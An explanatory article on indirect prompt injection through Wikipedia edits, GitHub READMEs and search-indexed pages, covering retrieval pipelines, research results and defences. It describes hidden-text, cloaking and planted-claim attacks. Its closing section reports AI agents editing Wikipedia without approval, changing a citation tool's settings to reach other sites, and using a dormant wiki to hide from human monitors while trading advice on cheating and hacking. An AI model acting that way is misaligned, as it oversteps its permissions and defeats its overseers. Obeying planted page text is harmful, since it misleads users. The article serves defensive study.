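# Prompt injection through Wikipedia, GitHub README files and search-indexed web pages

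## How text on a public page can act as an instruction

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. The attacker writes text that the model treats as an instruction, although it came from neither the software's developer nor its user. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves that text in a web page, an email or a file for the model to read. Browsing agents and AI search assistants are especially exposed because they take in text that strangers can write. A browsing agent opens web pages and can act on what it reads, for example by clicking, running commands or sending data. An AI search assistant is a chatbot that searches the web and answers from the pages it retrieves.

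Suppose a user asks a browsing agent to summarise a page about a coastal footpath. Near the bottom, the page's owner has added a sentence asking AI readers to end any summary with a kind word about otters. A careful assistant would leave the otters out, or mention that the page contains a request to AI systems. But the agent may follow the request and end its summary by praising otters. The page's owner has then decided a small part of what the user reads, without guessing a password or finding a bug in anyone's code.

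### One sequence of tokens

Software first has to fetch the page and extract its text. It then combines that text with the developer's instructions and the user's request to form the model input, which is everything the model receives at once. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, treats a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role that marks its source: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. When the assistant calls a tool such as a browser, the software adds the tool's response as a new message and runs the assistant again. The software also converts each message into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model receives all the tokens as a single sequence that includes markers for the roles.

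A language model may act on text in a web page because AI companies train these models on conversations in which the right response is usually to do what the text asks, however it is phrased. Since a request needs no special syntax, a sentence on a web page can look just like one.

Developers try to train models not to follow instructions found in such text. OpenAI's specification ranks the sources of instructions and puts tool outputs, including web pages, at the bottom, with "no authority by default". Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) has much the same rule for its Claude models, which should treat instructions inside search results or shared documents as information. The models should take into account that the instructions are there, but not follow them. Both documents describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match its specification.

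There is a mathematical version of the difficulty. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, write the model input as a trusted part followed by an untrusted part. A single function converts every token in both parts into a list of numbers, so the word "write" gets the same numbers in a developer's instruction as on a stranger's page. They then ask how well any detector could tell, from the model's internal numbers alone, which part a given piece of text came from. If the two sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

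P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two kinds of text differ inside the model. It is 0 when their distributions coincide and 1 when they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9 even the best detector is wrong one time in twenty, and the error vanishes only when there is no overlap at all.

Instructions and web pages share a vocabulary, so they overlap at the level of single tokens. A model does not base its decisions on single tokens, however, and its later layers mix in context that could in principle separate the two kinds of text. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that some overlap remains. They add that no finite amount of training can cover the endless ways of encoding the same content, and conclude that nothing inside such a model can guarantee perfect prevention. The theorem does not address how often attacks succeed, and it does not cover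 systems in which separate software decides whether an action may go ahead.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that the style of a text can largely override the label marking its source. They built "role probes", small classifiers that read a model's internal state and estimate whose text it is processing. They trained the probes on ordinary web text wrapped in each role label in turn, so that only the label differed. Then they gave the models text that sounded like a user but was labelled as tool output. In one model, the probe put the probability that the text was the user's at 88%, against 9% for a tool.

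This internal confusion correlates with the agent's behavior. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent followed the planted instructions, rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. The researchers wrote these attempts themselves, so the rates can't be used to estimate how often a page picked at random would work.

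Blunt commands fail more often than they used to. In a smaller test by the same researchers, in which an agent summarised a web page, ordinary planted commands succeeded 0–2% of the time on every model but one, where the rate was 26%. Ye and colleagues suspect that models have memorised what common attacks look like but still cannot reliably identify the source of a piece of text. They point to human testers who routinely achieve a 100% attack success rate against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. If they are right, a low success rate for familiar attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist unfamiliar ones.

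### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Riley Goodside published examples in which text submitted for translation made GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, do something other than translate it. The next day, Willison (2022), a programmer, proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He saw a parallel with SQL injection, an old attack on databases.

Programs query databases in a language called SQL. A careless program builds its query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, such as a username. If the visitor typed a fragment of SQL instead, the database runs it. The standard protection is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the query with a placeholder for the username and sends the username separately. The query's structure is fixed before the username is added, so if a visitor enters a command to delete a table, the database only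 searches for a user with that text as their name.

Willison wanted language models to take instructions in one slot and data in another. An OpenAI model already accepted the two separately, but text in the data slot could still override the instructions. Separate slots presumably don't help when the model then processes their contents together. By April 2023 Willison had added a note that truly separating the two looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on current architectures.

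The British government's National Cyber Security Centre now warns engineers against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. In December 2025, its technical director for platforms research, David C, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison leads people to expect a similar fix. A database handles instructions and data in inherently different ways, and a good fix for SQL injection enforces that difference. A language model only predicts the next token. Training a model to prioritise instructions, or marking which passages are data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. This can make attacks less likely, but David C doubts it will ever be as effective against prompt injection as parameterised queries are against SQL injection.

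He prefers an older idea, the "confused deputy", which is a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable" and thinks they may be a poor choice for systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

A programmer also knows in advance that a username is data, whereas text on a web page or in a document can be data or an instruction depending on what the user wants. Better labelling would not remove this difference. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing a line that asks for a finished report to be sent to a certain address. The line is content to report if the user wants a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asks the agent to carry out the document's instructions. A filter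 that looks only at the line cannot get both cases right. Always blocking it will produce false positives (harmless text flagged as an attack), and always allowing it will miss real attacks.

### From the user's text to a stranger's page

Goodside's examples were direct prompt injections, in which the attacker types the hostile text into the system. The attacker therefore needs access to the system, and usually targets the developer's product or its secret instructions. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*, the company had privately reported the weakness to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, four months before Willison's post.

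Indirect prompt injection dates from February 2023, when Greshake, Endres and colleagues pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker can put instructions where a model is likely to retrieve them, without touching the system itself. The person harmed is then an innocent user. The routes they listed include websites and social media posts that a search might return, and code that programmers import from public repositories. They tested the attack on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, which at the time could read whatever page the user had open in the browser. Instructions on the page steered the chatbot even when the user could not see them.

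Such hidden text, present in a page's source but not visible to a human visitor, makes an attack harder for people to notice, but a prompt injection doesn't have to be hidden. The otter sentence, for example, was in plain view. Text counts as an injection because of who wrote it. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the attacker as a third party, neither the user nor the AI, who gets instructions into the conversation.

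### Obeying an instruction and repeating a falsehood

Now suppose the owner of the footpath page includes no instruction but falsely writes that a ferry brings walkers back every evening. An AI search assistant retrieves the page and tells a user about the ferry, and the user finishes the walk with no ferry back. If the owner published the falsehood so that AI systems would retrieve and repeat it, it is a planted false claim.

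The harm from an obeyed instruction depends on what the agent can do. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) separates the "source", a way for an attacker to influence the system, from the "sink", a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. An attacker needs both. An agent that can only write summaries may embarrass its user, but if it can also read the user's mailbox and send messages, a sentence on the same page could do far more harm. According to David C, the most harm possible is whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

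*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system built on a language model that takes in its surroundings, keeps a record across interactions, plans, and acts on its surroundings through tools or other agents. Chu argues that every design choice that makes such a system more capable than a chatbot also gives attackers more to exploit.

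A planted false claim works even on a chatbot that can only answer questions, provided the model accepts the claim as true. Treating page text as information and never as a command doesn't help, because the claim is already information. Judgement about sources would help, and Anthropic asks Claude to be sceptical of unreliable websites.

Both harms can occur in one answer. Greshake and colleagues describe planted instructions that make a search chatbot summarise a source wrongly or conceal certain facts. The user gets a falsehood because the model obeyed an instruction, and ignoring that instruction would have prevented it. The two harms are also hard to tell apart when filtering. Early injections could be as crude as adding instructions for visiting AI agents to a Wikipedia article. Effective ones now resemble the tricks that con artists use on people, and OpenAI says that spotting one has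 become the same very difficult problem as spotting a lie.

### Who can write where

An attacker needs somewhere to put the text. Much of the public web consists of third-party text, which is written by someone other than the site's operator, such as a wiki edit, a file in a code project or a comment under an article. Wikipedia, the volunteer-written encyclopedia, and GitHub, where programmers publish code in project folders called repositories, consist almost entirely of third-party text. A repository usually opens with a README, a file that explains what the project does and how to install it.

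| | Who can write there | Who reviews the text | How fast it appears | Why agents tend to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Almost anyone, on most articles; some pages restrict editing | Volunteers and automated tools, mostly after publication | Usually at once; some pages hold edits for approval | Its reputation as a reference work and its prominence in search results |
| GitHub | Anyone, in a repository of their own; outsiders can comment or propose changes to other people's | The repository's owner; nobody has to approve a new repository first | At once for the owner's files and most comments; proposed changes wait for the owner | Coding agents normally work from the directions in README files |
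| Independent website | Its owner, and commenters or advertisers if the owner allows them | The owner | At once on the site; in search results once a search engine has indexed it | It matches the user's question and ranks well in a search |

Agents' trust in GitHub is partly deliberate. When a user asks a coding assistant to add a feature, OpenAI expects the assistant to act in line with the project's README, because the user has implicitly given that file some authority. The company's guidance is that a random web page "should not be trusted at all". A README from a stranger's repository is harder to classify, because an assistant should normally follow a README, but the stranger may have written anything in it.

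An independent site has less credibility than Wikipedia or GitHub, but its owner controls the server as well as the text. The owner can therefore use cloaking, which means serving one version of a page to AI agents and another to people or search engines' crawlers. Someone who edits a Wikipedia article or uploads a README cannot choose what each visitor receives.

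## How agents find pages and turn them into model input

A walker asks an AI search assistant how to get back from the coastal footpath in the evening. The page with the invented ferry and the request about otters is online, but it can affect the answer only if its text reaches the model. The assistant writes a search query, an index returns a ranked list of results, and the assistant picks some of them to read. A program called a fetcher downloads those pages or finds saved copies, and text extraction converts each page into text for the model input. Most planted pages fail at one of these steps and never reach the model.

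### Writing the query

AWS's *Web Search*, the documentation for Amazon's search tool, says that the model first decides whether a request needs current information. If it answers from its training data alone, no retrieved page can affect the answer. Otherwise, it writes one or more queries, reads the results, and can reword the query and search again before answering. OpenAI distinguishes this kind of search from a simpler one, in which the model sends the user's query to the search tool and passes on the response without planning.

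The attacker has to guess the queries, because the model writes them after the page is published. For the walker, the model might search for ferry timetables, buses or the name of the nearest village. Repeated searching makes guessing easier, since each new query returns another set of results. A page that the model reads early can also influence what it searches for next. But more searches are more likely to turn up the ferry company's own timetable, which would contradict the planted page.

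A user can bypass search by pasting in a web address, and then search ranking offers no protection. Naming a page has nearly the same effect. In an example from Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, a user asks Claude to read the README of a particular repository, and Claude uses search only to locate the file before fetching it.

### Ranking and snippets

Search results can't include a page that isn't in the index. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* lists common reasons why a page might be missing: it is new or rarely visited, it requires a login, the site blocks crawlers, or scripts load most of the content. A website that an attacker has just set up may therefore not be in the index.

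Most planted pages that enter the index don't appear in search results, because a search returns only a few results and many other pages compete for those places. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) scanned the web for planted instructions. They found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular sites and a concentration on sites ranked between 100,000th and one millionth. Such sites presumably do badly in searches on popular subjects.

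A page without much of a reputation can rank high for an obscure query, such as one about the evening ferry from a particular beach, because few other pages answer it. AWS recommends its search tool for specialised questions on which the model's own knowledge is limited. On those questions, the model is more likely to retrieve a little-known page and less likely to detect false information on it.

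With the tool described in OpenAI's *Web search*, developers can limit a search in advance to as many as 100 domains, or block as many as 100. In the documentation's example, which is a question about a diabetes drug, the developer allows five medical sites and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. Such a list would keep out the footpath page, but it suits a medical product better than a general assistant. The filter also applies to whole sites, so a developer who allows GitHub allows every README on it.

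Each result from Amazon's tool consists of a title, an address and a snippet, a short extract from the page. The model can write its answer from these alone, so a planted sentence in the snippet enters the model input even if the model never opens the page. Snippets leave out most of a page, which gives some protection against instructions further down.

### Picking a page

Claude selects "the most promising results" from the list and fetches their full text, according to Anthropic. OpenAI's reasoning models can open a page and also search within it. The model chooses pages using only the title, address and snippet, all of which the page's owner can influence. A model that chooses well would pick the ferry company's site over a stranger's page about a footpath, if the ferry company's site is in the list.

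Anthropic also lets Claude fetch only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for example in the user's message or in an earlier search or fetch result. Anthropic made this rule to limit data theft, because an agent that could compose any address could put private data in one and so send it to whoever runs the server. The rule does less against planted text. Links on a fetched page presumably count as part of the fetch result, so one planted page can still lead the agent to another.

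The user may never learn that the model read the page. OpenAI notes that a model often consults more sources than it cites. A developer can request the complete list, but someone who checks only the links in the answer could miss a page that influenced it.

### Cached copies and live fetches

Once the assistant has picked the footpath page, it may read the live page or a copy that the company saved earlier. This largely determines how long an edit takes to reach a model. A live fetch contacts the site during the request, so it includes an edit made a minute ago. A cached copy includes the edit only if the company saved the page after the edit was published. Snippets have the same delay because they come from the index.

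Companies differ in whether they use live pages or stored copies. AWS currently serves both searches and page fetches from its own index and cache, even to customers who have allowed outside access. OpenAI's search tool for developers uses live access unless the developer turns it off. Anthropic automatically caches fetched pages and warns that the content may not match the latest version.

Google's *URL context* describes a tool that uses both cached and live pages for Gemini models. When a user supplies an address, the tool looks in Google's index cache first and fetches the page live only if the cache doesn't have it, as can happen with a very new page. A new page can therefore reach the model at once, while an edit to a cached page has to wait until the cache updates. Google Cloud's *URL context* warns that some of the information may be out of date.

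Caching has some value as a defence. If someone removes a planted edit after an hour, a cache that saved the page before or after that hour never contains it. As of May 2026, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, served cached results by default. OpenAI's *Config basics* lists reduced exposure to prompt injection from arbitrary live pages as a benefit, but still tells users to treat the results as untrusted. The default switches to live pages when the user gives Codex full access to the computer, which is also when an injection could do the most damage.

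*Indexed Web Search* (2026) describes a compromise added to Codex on 22 June 2026. The agent sends live search queries but can open only pages that the server has approved. This should keep out pages that nobody has indexed yet, but it does little against a malicious edit to an approved page if the agent receives the current version.

A cache can also preserve the attack. If the saved copy includes the planted text, the model will keep reading that text until the copy is refreshed, even if the site's editors have deleted it from the live page. OpenAI promises no refresh time for any particular address and acknowledges that cached pages can contain malicious instructions. Its results also may not show when it saved the page. Someone investigating a strange answer may therefore open the live page, find nothing wrong, and have no easy way to tell what text the model was given.

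Classmethod's *The story about how Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* describes a similar case without an attacker. A developer asked Claude about a size limit in the workplace chat program Slack. Claude answered 101 rows and 10,000 characters and cited the official documentation, which gave 201 rows and 20,000 characters. Changing the model and asking again made no difference. The developer concluded that the most likely cause was an outdated copy in the fetch tool's cache. Developers who use Anthropic's programming interface can bypass this cache. If a cached copy contained a planted falsehood, changing the model or asking again would presumably not correct it either.

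### What text extraction keeps

The fetcher receives a page's source as HTML, which uses tags to mark headings, links and paragraphs. Style rules control how the page looks and can hide text from view. Ordinary sites often do this, for example with a menu that opens only when someone clicks it.

A browser applies a page's style rules before displaying it, so text hidden by those rules doesn't appear on screen. A simple extractor keeps all the text in the HTML and discards the tags and styles, including the rules that hid text. In the model input, a hidden sentence then looks just like the sentences around it, and nothing shows that it was hidden. A user who opens the page to check won't find the sentence.

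Developers extract text this way because providers charge by the token and models can take in only a limited number of tokens. Anthropic estimates that an average 10-kilobyte web page comes to about 2,500 tokens and a large 100-kilobyte documentation page to about 25,000. A small independent test, *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, suggests that Anthropic's fetch tool strips out styling before the text reaches the model. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, styling had used up all the space available for one page's content. Both findings rest on Claude's own description of what it received, so they are suggestive at best.

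Some planted text is lost at this stage. Anthropic's fetch tool cannot read pages that use JavaScript to build their content in the browser, so it misses any text that appears only that way. A developer can also set a maximum length, beyond which the tool cuts off the page. Versions of the tool since February 2026 also let Claude write code that extracts the relevant parts of a page before Claude reads it. Anthropic presents this filter as a way to save tokens without making the answers worse. If the walker wants a page for its ferry times, the filter might well drop the request about otters, but it would keep the false ferry time.

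Saxton (2026) tested this on a small scale in *Hidden prompts in web content*. In September 2026 he put up a fake council page about bin collections, planted six instructions for AI readers in it, and asked the AI agents he runs at home about the bins. Five of the instructions were invisible to a person, and the sixth was a visible note. Together they asked the agents to write a file, run a command, create a task, email his configuration files to an outside address, start another agent, and tell him that the £52 subscription was free.

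Four of the six instructions, including the visible note, survived extraction and reached the model as ordinary page text. The extractor dropped the other two because they were in parts of the HTML that it doesn't count as text. Saxton asked his question in three ways, once through an agent that could run commands, write files and send email. Each time he got the correct price and collection days, along with a list of the four instructions marked as untrusted. When he checked afterwards, the agents had carried out none of them. He was pleased but doesn't rely on these refusals, since the next page will use different words, and "a refusal the model chooses is a behaviour, not a control". A test of one page with one person's agents is too small to show how often such refusals fail, but it does show that hidden text can easily reach a model and that the model may still ignore it.

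Not every agent works from extracted text. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes browsing agents that read the page's structure from inside the browser, agents that look at screenshots, and agents that do both. An agent with only a screenshot sees roughly what a person would see, which should protect it from most hidden text. But it also reads the words inside pictures and advertisements, which an agent limited to the page's structure may miss. Using both methods gives an agent a fuller view of the page but also exposes it to more kinds of attack.

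### Comparing four page formats

If extraction removes useful clues, a model that receives more of the page should obey fewer planted instructions. Khodayari and colleagues tested this with 100 different instructions they had found on real web pages. They gave each page to 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary, for a total of 5,200 runs. They read every response to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction and whether it had pointed it out.

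| Format | What the model receives | Followed the instruction | Ended in an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The text alone, without tags or styles | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | The page's source, including tags, scripts and comments | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | Everything the server sent, including headers (technical information that comes before the page) | 0.2% | 25.8% |
| Rendered snapshot | A structured outline of the page after a browser has built it | 1.1% | 3.5% |

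Plain text did worst, which the researchers attribute to the loss of clues. HTML and raw responses keep the markup around a hidden instruction, and a snapshot keeps information about what is visible. In plain text, the instruction reads like part of the article. Ye and colleagues found that models judge the source of a text largely by its style, which is consistent with this explanation because plain text leaves little else to judge by.

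The low attack success rates for HTML and raw responses make these formats look safer than they are. Both are long and often exceeded the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once, with small models failing most often. A model that fails before producing a summary cannot follow the injected instructions, so the run counts as a failed attack.

Snapshots are a fairer comparison with plain text than HTML is. Models followed the instruction 1.1% of the time with both snapshots and HTML, but the error rate for snapshots was only 3.5%, so failures cannot account for much of their advantage over plain text. Failures probably don't explain all of HTML's advantage either. If models had followed the instruction in 8% of the failed HTML runs, the small models' rate on plain text, the overall rate for HTML would have been about 2.7%.

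However, a format can remove the planted instruction along with the clues. Plain text, for example, contains no headers, where the same researchers' web scan found about half of all planted instructions. Some of the 100 instructions may therefore never have appeared in the plain text, in which case 3.9% would be an underestimate for those the model could read.

Model size mattered most on plain text. The three small models, with up to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), followed the injected instructions in 8% of those runs, or about 24 out of 300. The other groups ranged from 2.4% to 3.4%. Across all formats, large models followed the instructions slightly more often than medium-sized ones, at 1.2% against 0.6%, but the difference means little because there were only 14 and 12 successful attacks.

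The two closed models, whose sizes are not public, were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini. They followed the injected instructions in five of 800 runs. Neither is a leading model any more, and OpenAI's search documentation now recommends GPT-6 Astra. The experiment included no models from Anthropic or Google.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested only summarisation, using instructions that happened to be on the web, many of them crude. The models had no tools, so the rates do not measure how often attackers take over complete agents. The researchers expect that other tasks and longer workflows could be more or less vulnerable. For a developer choosing a format, the differences between rows are more useful than the rates themselves. Giving the model some of the page's structure seems to help, if the result still fits in its context window.

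Models that warned about a planted instruction did not always ignore it. Closed models pointed out the instruction in 25.1% of runs and small models in 4.8%, which is consistent with small models obeying more often. But in six runs, a model recognised the instruction as malicious and still followed it. Some switched to German, adopted the style requested on the page, or produced the requested output with a warning about the page. A monitoring system that treated a warning as proof of a failed attack would have misclassified all six runs.

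## Wikipedia edits as a route

An assistant's search results may never include a new website about a coastal footpath, but they will probably include Wikipedia's article on the nearest village, which almost anyone can edit. Wikipedia has more than 67 million articles across 300 languages (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*), so even a small village is likely to have one. Someone who wants walkers to hear about the invented ferry could add it to that article instead of building a site that ranks. The difficulty is that the sentence then has to survive Wikipedia's reviewers until an assistant reads it.

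### From the edit box to the live page

When an editor submits an edit, Wikipedia's software first checks it against edit filters, which are rules that volunteers write to catch known patterns of abuse. A filter can block the edit, warn the editor, or let the edit through with a tag for reviewers. If no filter blocks the edit, the software saves it as a new revision, and on most articles the next visitor gets that revision.

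Bots assess a new edit within seconds and undo it if it looks like clear vandalism. Volunteers known as patrollers watch a feed of recent changes, using tools that pick out suspicious edits. Other editors keep watchlists of articles they care about and check them for changes. Undoing an edit is easy because the software keeps every earlier revision.

The filter would probably block a string of insults, and a bot would detect the deletion of half the article. The request for a kind word about otters might pass both because it is polite and correctly spelled. But a patroller who read it would easily see that it didn't belong, since there is no reason for an encyclopedia article to address AI systems.

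Wikipedia's review is probably better at stopping planted instructions than planted false claims, such as a mention of a village ferry that doesn't exist. A patroller in another country can't tell from the sentence that the claim is false. Wikipedia's rules allow editors to remove a claim that has no source, but a patroller in a hurry may leave a harmless-looking line about transport. The person most likely to remove it is someone who knows the village and follows the article.

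Administrators can also protect a page. The most common form of protection on English Wikipedia limits editing to accounts that are at least four days old and have made at least ten edits. A stricter level requires 30 days and 500 edits. Administrators mostly protect pages that have already had problems, so anyone can probably edit the village article.

Wikipedia can hold edits from new and unregistered users until a reviewer accepts them. English Wikipedia does this on a small number of pages, while German Wikipedia does it on nearly all its articles. An assistant that opens a German article without logging in should normally get the last accepted version, but if it requests the latest source, it could receive an unreviewed edit. Reviewers mainly look for obvious vandalism, so they might accept a harmful edit that looks ordinary.

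A new Wikipedia article faces more obstacles than an edit to an existing one. On English Wikipedia, a brand-new account cannot publish an article directly, and the site normally asks search engines not to list a new article while it awaits review. An edit to an established article avoids that wait and appears on a page that search engines already list.

Editors write articles in wikitext, a markup language that the software turns into the page readers see. The source can also contain text that readers don't see, such as notes to other editors, so someone can add text to an article without changing its appearance. However, patrollers usually compare two revisions of the source side by side, and the comparison includes these hidden additions.

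Hidden text in an article's source may not reach the model. Wikipedia's software leaves editors' hidden notes out of the page it sends to a browser, so an assistant receives them if it downloads the source but not if it fetches the ordinary page.

### An instruction in a mock Wikipedia page

In 2023, Greshake and colleagues showed that such an edit might need little text. They built a mock search application on an OpenAI model and gave it tools that returned prepared content instead of contacting real websites. In the test, a user asked about Albert Einstein, and the application retrieved a Wikipedia page with a short instruction hidden in its source. The model followed the instruction to run another search and retrieved a second text by the same attacker.

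This second text can be as long and as blatant as the attacker likes, because the user never sees it. It can also be hosted outside Wikipedia, where the site's volunteers cannot remove it. They can only revert the short instruction that leads to it. This protects anyone whose assistant reads the article afterwards, unless the assistant uses an old copy.

To try the same attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, the researchers would have had to publish the instruction and let a search engine index it. They chose not to plant instructions in any public source that other people's searches might retrieve. The demonstration therefore did not test whether a planted instruction would get past Wikipedia's edit filters and patrollers or rank high enough in search results to be retrieved. It also gave the model hidden source text, which an assistant reading the ordinary Wikipedia page might not receive. It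 shows that a model of that period would follow a planted instruction to a second one, but it does not measure how often attacks through real Wikipedia edits would succeed.

An attacker can benefit from Wikipedia without editing it. In a test on the real Bing Chat, Greshake and colleagues used a page on their own computer to instruct the chatbot not to use the New York Times as a source. The chatbot then told them that the newspaper was known for misinformation and, when asked for evidence, summarised a Wikipedia article about controversies at the paper. The attacker had chosen the conclusion, and Wikipedia's reputation made it more convincing. Wikipedia's patrollers could not have stopped this because there was no bad edit to revert.

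### How long bad edits last

Figures on how quickly editors remove bad edits come from research on a different attack. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an attacker could get malicious text into the copies of Wikipedia that developers use to train models. Wikipedia publishes these copies, called snapshots, on a regular schedule. If a bad edit is live when Wikipedia copies the article, the snapshot keeps it permanently, even if an editor reverts it minutes later.

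To estimate how long an attacker's edit would stay up, the researchers collected all edits to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022. They identified reversions by looking for phrases that editors often use when undoing an edit. They assumed that each reversion undid the edit immediately before it, and measured the time between the two. Making malicious edits and timing their removal would have given the most accurate answer, but the researchers considered this unethical and changed nothing on Wikipedia.

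| Time since the edit | Share of reverted edits that were still live |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | About 50% |
| 30 minutes | About 35% |
| 1 hour | About 32% |
| 1 day | About 10% |

Half of the reverted edits were removed within about five minutes, presumably by bots and patrollers watching the feed. Removal then slowed sharply. Of the edits that survived the first half hour, about nine in ten were still there at the end of the hour, and more than a quarter lasted a day. An edit that gets past the fast checks may stay until someone happens to read the article and notices it.

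The 35% of edits that lasted longer than half an hour is a share of the edits that somebody eventually reverted, not of all malicious edits. The data omit false claims that nobody noticed and edits that a filter blocked before they were saved. They also include honest mistakes and changes that other editors disagreed with, which may take longer to revert than vandalism. Carlini and colleagues note that their method underestimates how long a bad edit lasted if other edits came between it and the reversion.

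For training snapshots, the researchers combined these times with estimates of when the software would copy each article. An attacker's edit fails if it arrives after the copy or if someone reverts it before then. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in a snapshot. They call the estimate conservative, but it assumes that nothing else stops the attacker. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans abusive addresses, so they don't expect anyone to reach 6.5%.

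That 6.5% says nothing about live retrieval, which has no snapshot to aim for. An assistant that fetches the current article will read a bad edit if a user asks a relevant question while the edit is up. The expected number of affected readings is

N = r × t

where r is how often assistants read the article and t is how long the edit stays live. Suppose assistants read the village article once an hour on average. A ferry that an editor removes after five minutes has about a one in twelve chance of being read. If it lasts a day, assistants will read it about 24 times.

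Edits that are reverted slowly therefore account for most of the exposure. Out of every 100 reverted edits in the study, the 50 reverted fastest were live for at most about four hours in total, while the ten reverted slowest were live for at least 240. If assistants read all articles equally often, an attacker would gain far more from the few edits that escape notice than from the many that last a few minutes.

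However, assistants read some articles more often than others, and popular articles presumably have more people watching them, so an attacker will seldom find one with many readers and few reviewers. Carlini and colleagues suggest that attackers might choose less active articles or languages with fewer moderators. The village article fits that description. Few people ask about the village, but those who do may have no other source on the evening ferry.

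The researchers also found that 22 of 35 other language editions were easier to poison than the English one. The estimated rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They attribute most of the difference to smaller editions having more predictable snapshots, which doesn't affect an assistant that reads the live site. A shortage of reviewers would affect it, but the study doesn't measure that separately.

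For an assistant that reads cached copies, t is how long the edit stays in the cache, which the reversion times don't measure. Those times are also more than four years old and predate the large amounts of AI-written text that Wikipedia's volunteers now handle. Reversion could be faster or slower in 2026.

One defence Carlini and colleagues proposed for Wikipedia snapshots could also work for search. Wikipedia would hold each snapshot for a day and apply any reversions that trusted editors made in the meantime. By their figures, waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. An AI search company could prefer revisions that have stood for a day, although its answers about current events would be a day late.

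### Passages that reviewers might accept

Reversion times don't measure how many false statements reviewers never notice. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) addressed this question with a small study. Three volunteers with experience editing Wikipedia judged whether each of 150 passages, formatted as Wikipedia paragraphs, would be likely to survive Wikipedia's volunteer review of new pages. The passages came from three methods of altering text to mislead AI systems, with 50 from each.

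The volunteers rated 78% of one set as likely to survive, compared with 34% and 12% of the other two. They agreed with one another fairly well, scoring 0.68 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The way an attacker writes a passage can therefore greatly affect how it looks to an experienced editor.

Qian treats the 78% result as preliminary evidence about how plausible the passages look. It does not estimate how many such passages would survive on Wikipedia. Qian warns that three volunteers may not be representative of active patrollers, and that the study left out most of what makes review effective. A real patroller can see the account's age and earlier edits, and reads the passage in an article, next to text that may contradict it. Other editors can still remove the passage after the first review.

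The study also included no genuine text for comparison. All 150 passages came from attacks, so it can't show how often the volunteers would have accepted real Wikipedia paragraphs. If they would have accepted only 80%, they could hardly tell the most successful set of altered passages from genuine text, but if they would have accepted nearly all, they were still noticing something wrong with some of the altered passages.

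A false statement that survives on Wikipedia gains much of its credibility from the site. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, publishes on sites with little standing of their own. The ferry claim would appear under Wikipedia's name, and an assistant that trusts the whole site would have no reason to doubt that one sentence. However, the attacker gives up control, since anyone who checks the timetable can delete the claim.

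### Agents that edit

None of these studies changed a live Wikipedia article, so none documents a real edit that hijacked a deployed assistant. OpenAI's description of early injections mentions a Wikipedia article containing instructions to visiting agents, which suggests that people have at least tried this but is not evidence that an agent obeyed.

In one reported case, a Wikipedia editor tried to control an AI agent. Volunteers had noticed that the account TomWikiAssist was an AI agent editing without approval, and they blocked it indefinitely, according to Particle News, a news aggregator. English Wikipedia allows bots only if their operators disclose them and the community approves them. Since 20 March 2026, it has also banned using language models to generate or rewrite article text, with narrow exceptions.

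An editor also tried to set off a trigger that makes Anthropic's Claude models refuse to continue. If the editor did this by leaving text for the agent to read, it was an indirect prompt injection, although the aim was to protect the encyclopedia. In posts after the block, the agent said the attempt had failed, but this is weak evidence because the agent was protesting against its treatment. Gizmodo reported that its operator, Bryan Jacobs, said he "might have suggested" it write about the episode. He called the ban an overreaction and objected to the attempted "killswitch".

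Agents now edit wikis as well as read them. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, reported unapproved edits by agents it believes OpenAI operated. *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that most were tests in areas ordinary readers don't see, but some changed the settings of a citation tool, apparently so that the agents could use it to fetch data from other sites.

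A wiki with few active volunteers can fare much worse. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had used DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language programming wiki that anyone can edit, as a private message board for about two months. Independent researchers attributed more than 15,000 edits to AI agents, or roughly 250 a day. The agents exchanged advice on cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors.

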